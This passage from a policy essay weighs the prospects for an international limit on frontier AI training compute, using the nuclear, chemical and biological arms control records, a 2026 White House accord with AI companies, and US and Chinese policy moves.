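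Delaney breaks the whole argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field (70 per cent).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

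Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI development. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points increases the result to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 15 per cent. It would be unwise to rest an agreement on these odds, but they are high enough that governments should take the danger of sabotage seriously, whether or not they like the idea.

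A different approach would make winning the race matter less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If resilience worked, it would reduce what a state could gain by cheating, much as gas masks made gas less useful. But resilience would probably work better against cyberattacks than against weapons nobody has invented yet, which are hard to prepare for.

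### Two readings of the germ weapons treaty

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former politicians, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its supporting material cites the BWC, negotiated during the Cold War, as proof that states can cooperate despite distrust and hostility.

Critics replied that the BWC was an unfortunate example, because it had no verification and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme after signing. The organisers said this history was why their text asked for verification and enforcement. They suggested an agency that could inspect AI companies, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants.

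The BWC is only weak evidence that hostile governments can sign a treaty, because neither superpower gave up anything it wanted by signing. The United States had already renounced the weapons, and the Soviet Union meant to keep them. An AI limit would require both sides to give up something valuable. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is a better precedent, since both superpowers destroyed weapons they had deployed and let inspectors watch.

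Wasil and colleagues conclude from five case studies that any international AI agreement will likely need verification. They think the lack of it undermined the BWC, which relied too much on self-reporting by states. The Soviet case supports them. Syria's chemical attacks show that verification isn't enough if nobody punishes the violator.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that armed forces want the capabilities a pause on AI would forbid, and that states will break treaties unless someone threatens force. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is too sweeping, because most BWC members seem to have kept their promise without any such threat. However, many of them never wanted biological weapons, and the same would not be true of advanced AI.

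### Promises in late 2026

No government has promised to limit the compute used for training. The most prominent commitments come from companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of control:

- Developers monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
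- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed in early December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

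These dates will make it easier to see whether the companies keep their word. But the accord sets no limit on how powerful a model may be, so a company could comply fully and still train a model using more than 10^27 operations. The accord also leaves out every Chinese developer.

The American government has taken some steps of its own. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight in June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that in August the White House discussed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but refused to publish it. Nolan also describes the FRONTIER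 Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. The White House framework may have merits at home, but it will not reassure China, which can't read it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". In November, he proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Unlike the accord, his proposed laws would bind American companies, but China could carry on. If the American lead is only a few months, a 90-day wait could use up much of it.

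On 3 November China's economic planning agency also said the country would speed up domestic AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. This suggests that at least some influential people in Beijing take the danger seriously, though Delaney notes that Chinese insiders tend to be more sceptical than American ones that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Neither the essay nor the planned legislation commits China to anything abroad.

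At a British summit in 2023, China, the United States and more than a dozen other governments declared that many AI risks are international and that countries should cooperate to address them. The declaration contains no limits, inspections or penalties.

### Frontier AI beside the three records

This table compares the proposed compute limit with the nuclear, chemical and biological cases. The last column gives the level of confidence in each comparison, not the chance that an agreement would succeed.

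| Condition | Closest case | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Nuclear | The limit would restrict civilian work, as caps on uranium enrichment do, but with much more money at stake. | Low |
| Military value | Nuclear | States may think that AI could decide a war. | Medium |
| Clarity of the rule | Nuclear | The limit is a number, like a cap on warheads, though it would go out of date faster. | Medium |
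| Number of parties | Nuclear | Few countries can train the largest models now, but more will be able to later. | Medium |
| Danger to the owner | Biological | An accident could spread far beyond the people who caused it. | Medium |
| Stigma | Nuclear, in its early years | Leading governments are proud of the technology. | High |
| Reprisals | Nuclear | States have sabotaged and bombed nuclear programmes, but not those of nuclear-armed rivals. | Low |
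| Detecting a very large training run | Nuclear | Inspectors can count chips and look for large power supplies. | Medium |
| Detecting a smaller run as methods improve | Biological | The work could fit in an ordinary building and look like normal business. | Medium |
| Secrets exposed by inspection | Biological | Inspectors could learn things that rival companies and armed forces badly want to know. | High |
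| Punishment by an international body | Chemical | The United States and China can veto Security Council action against themselves, as Russia did for Syria. | High |
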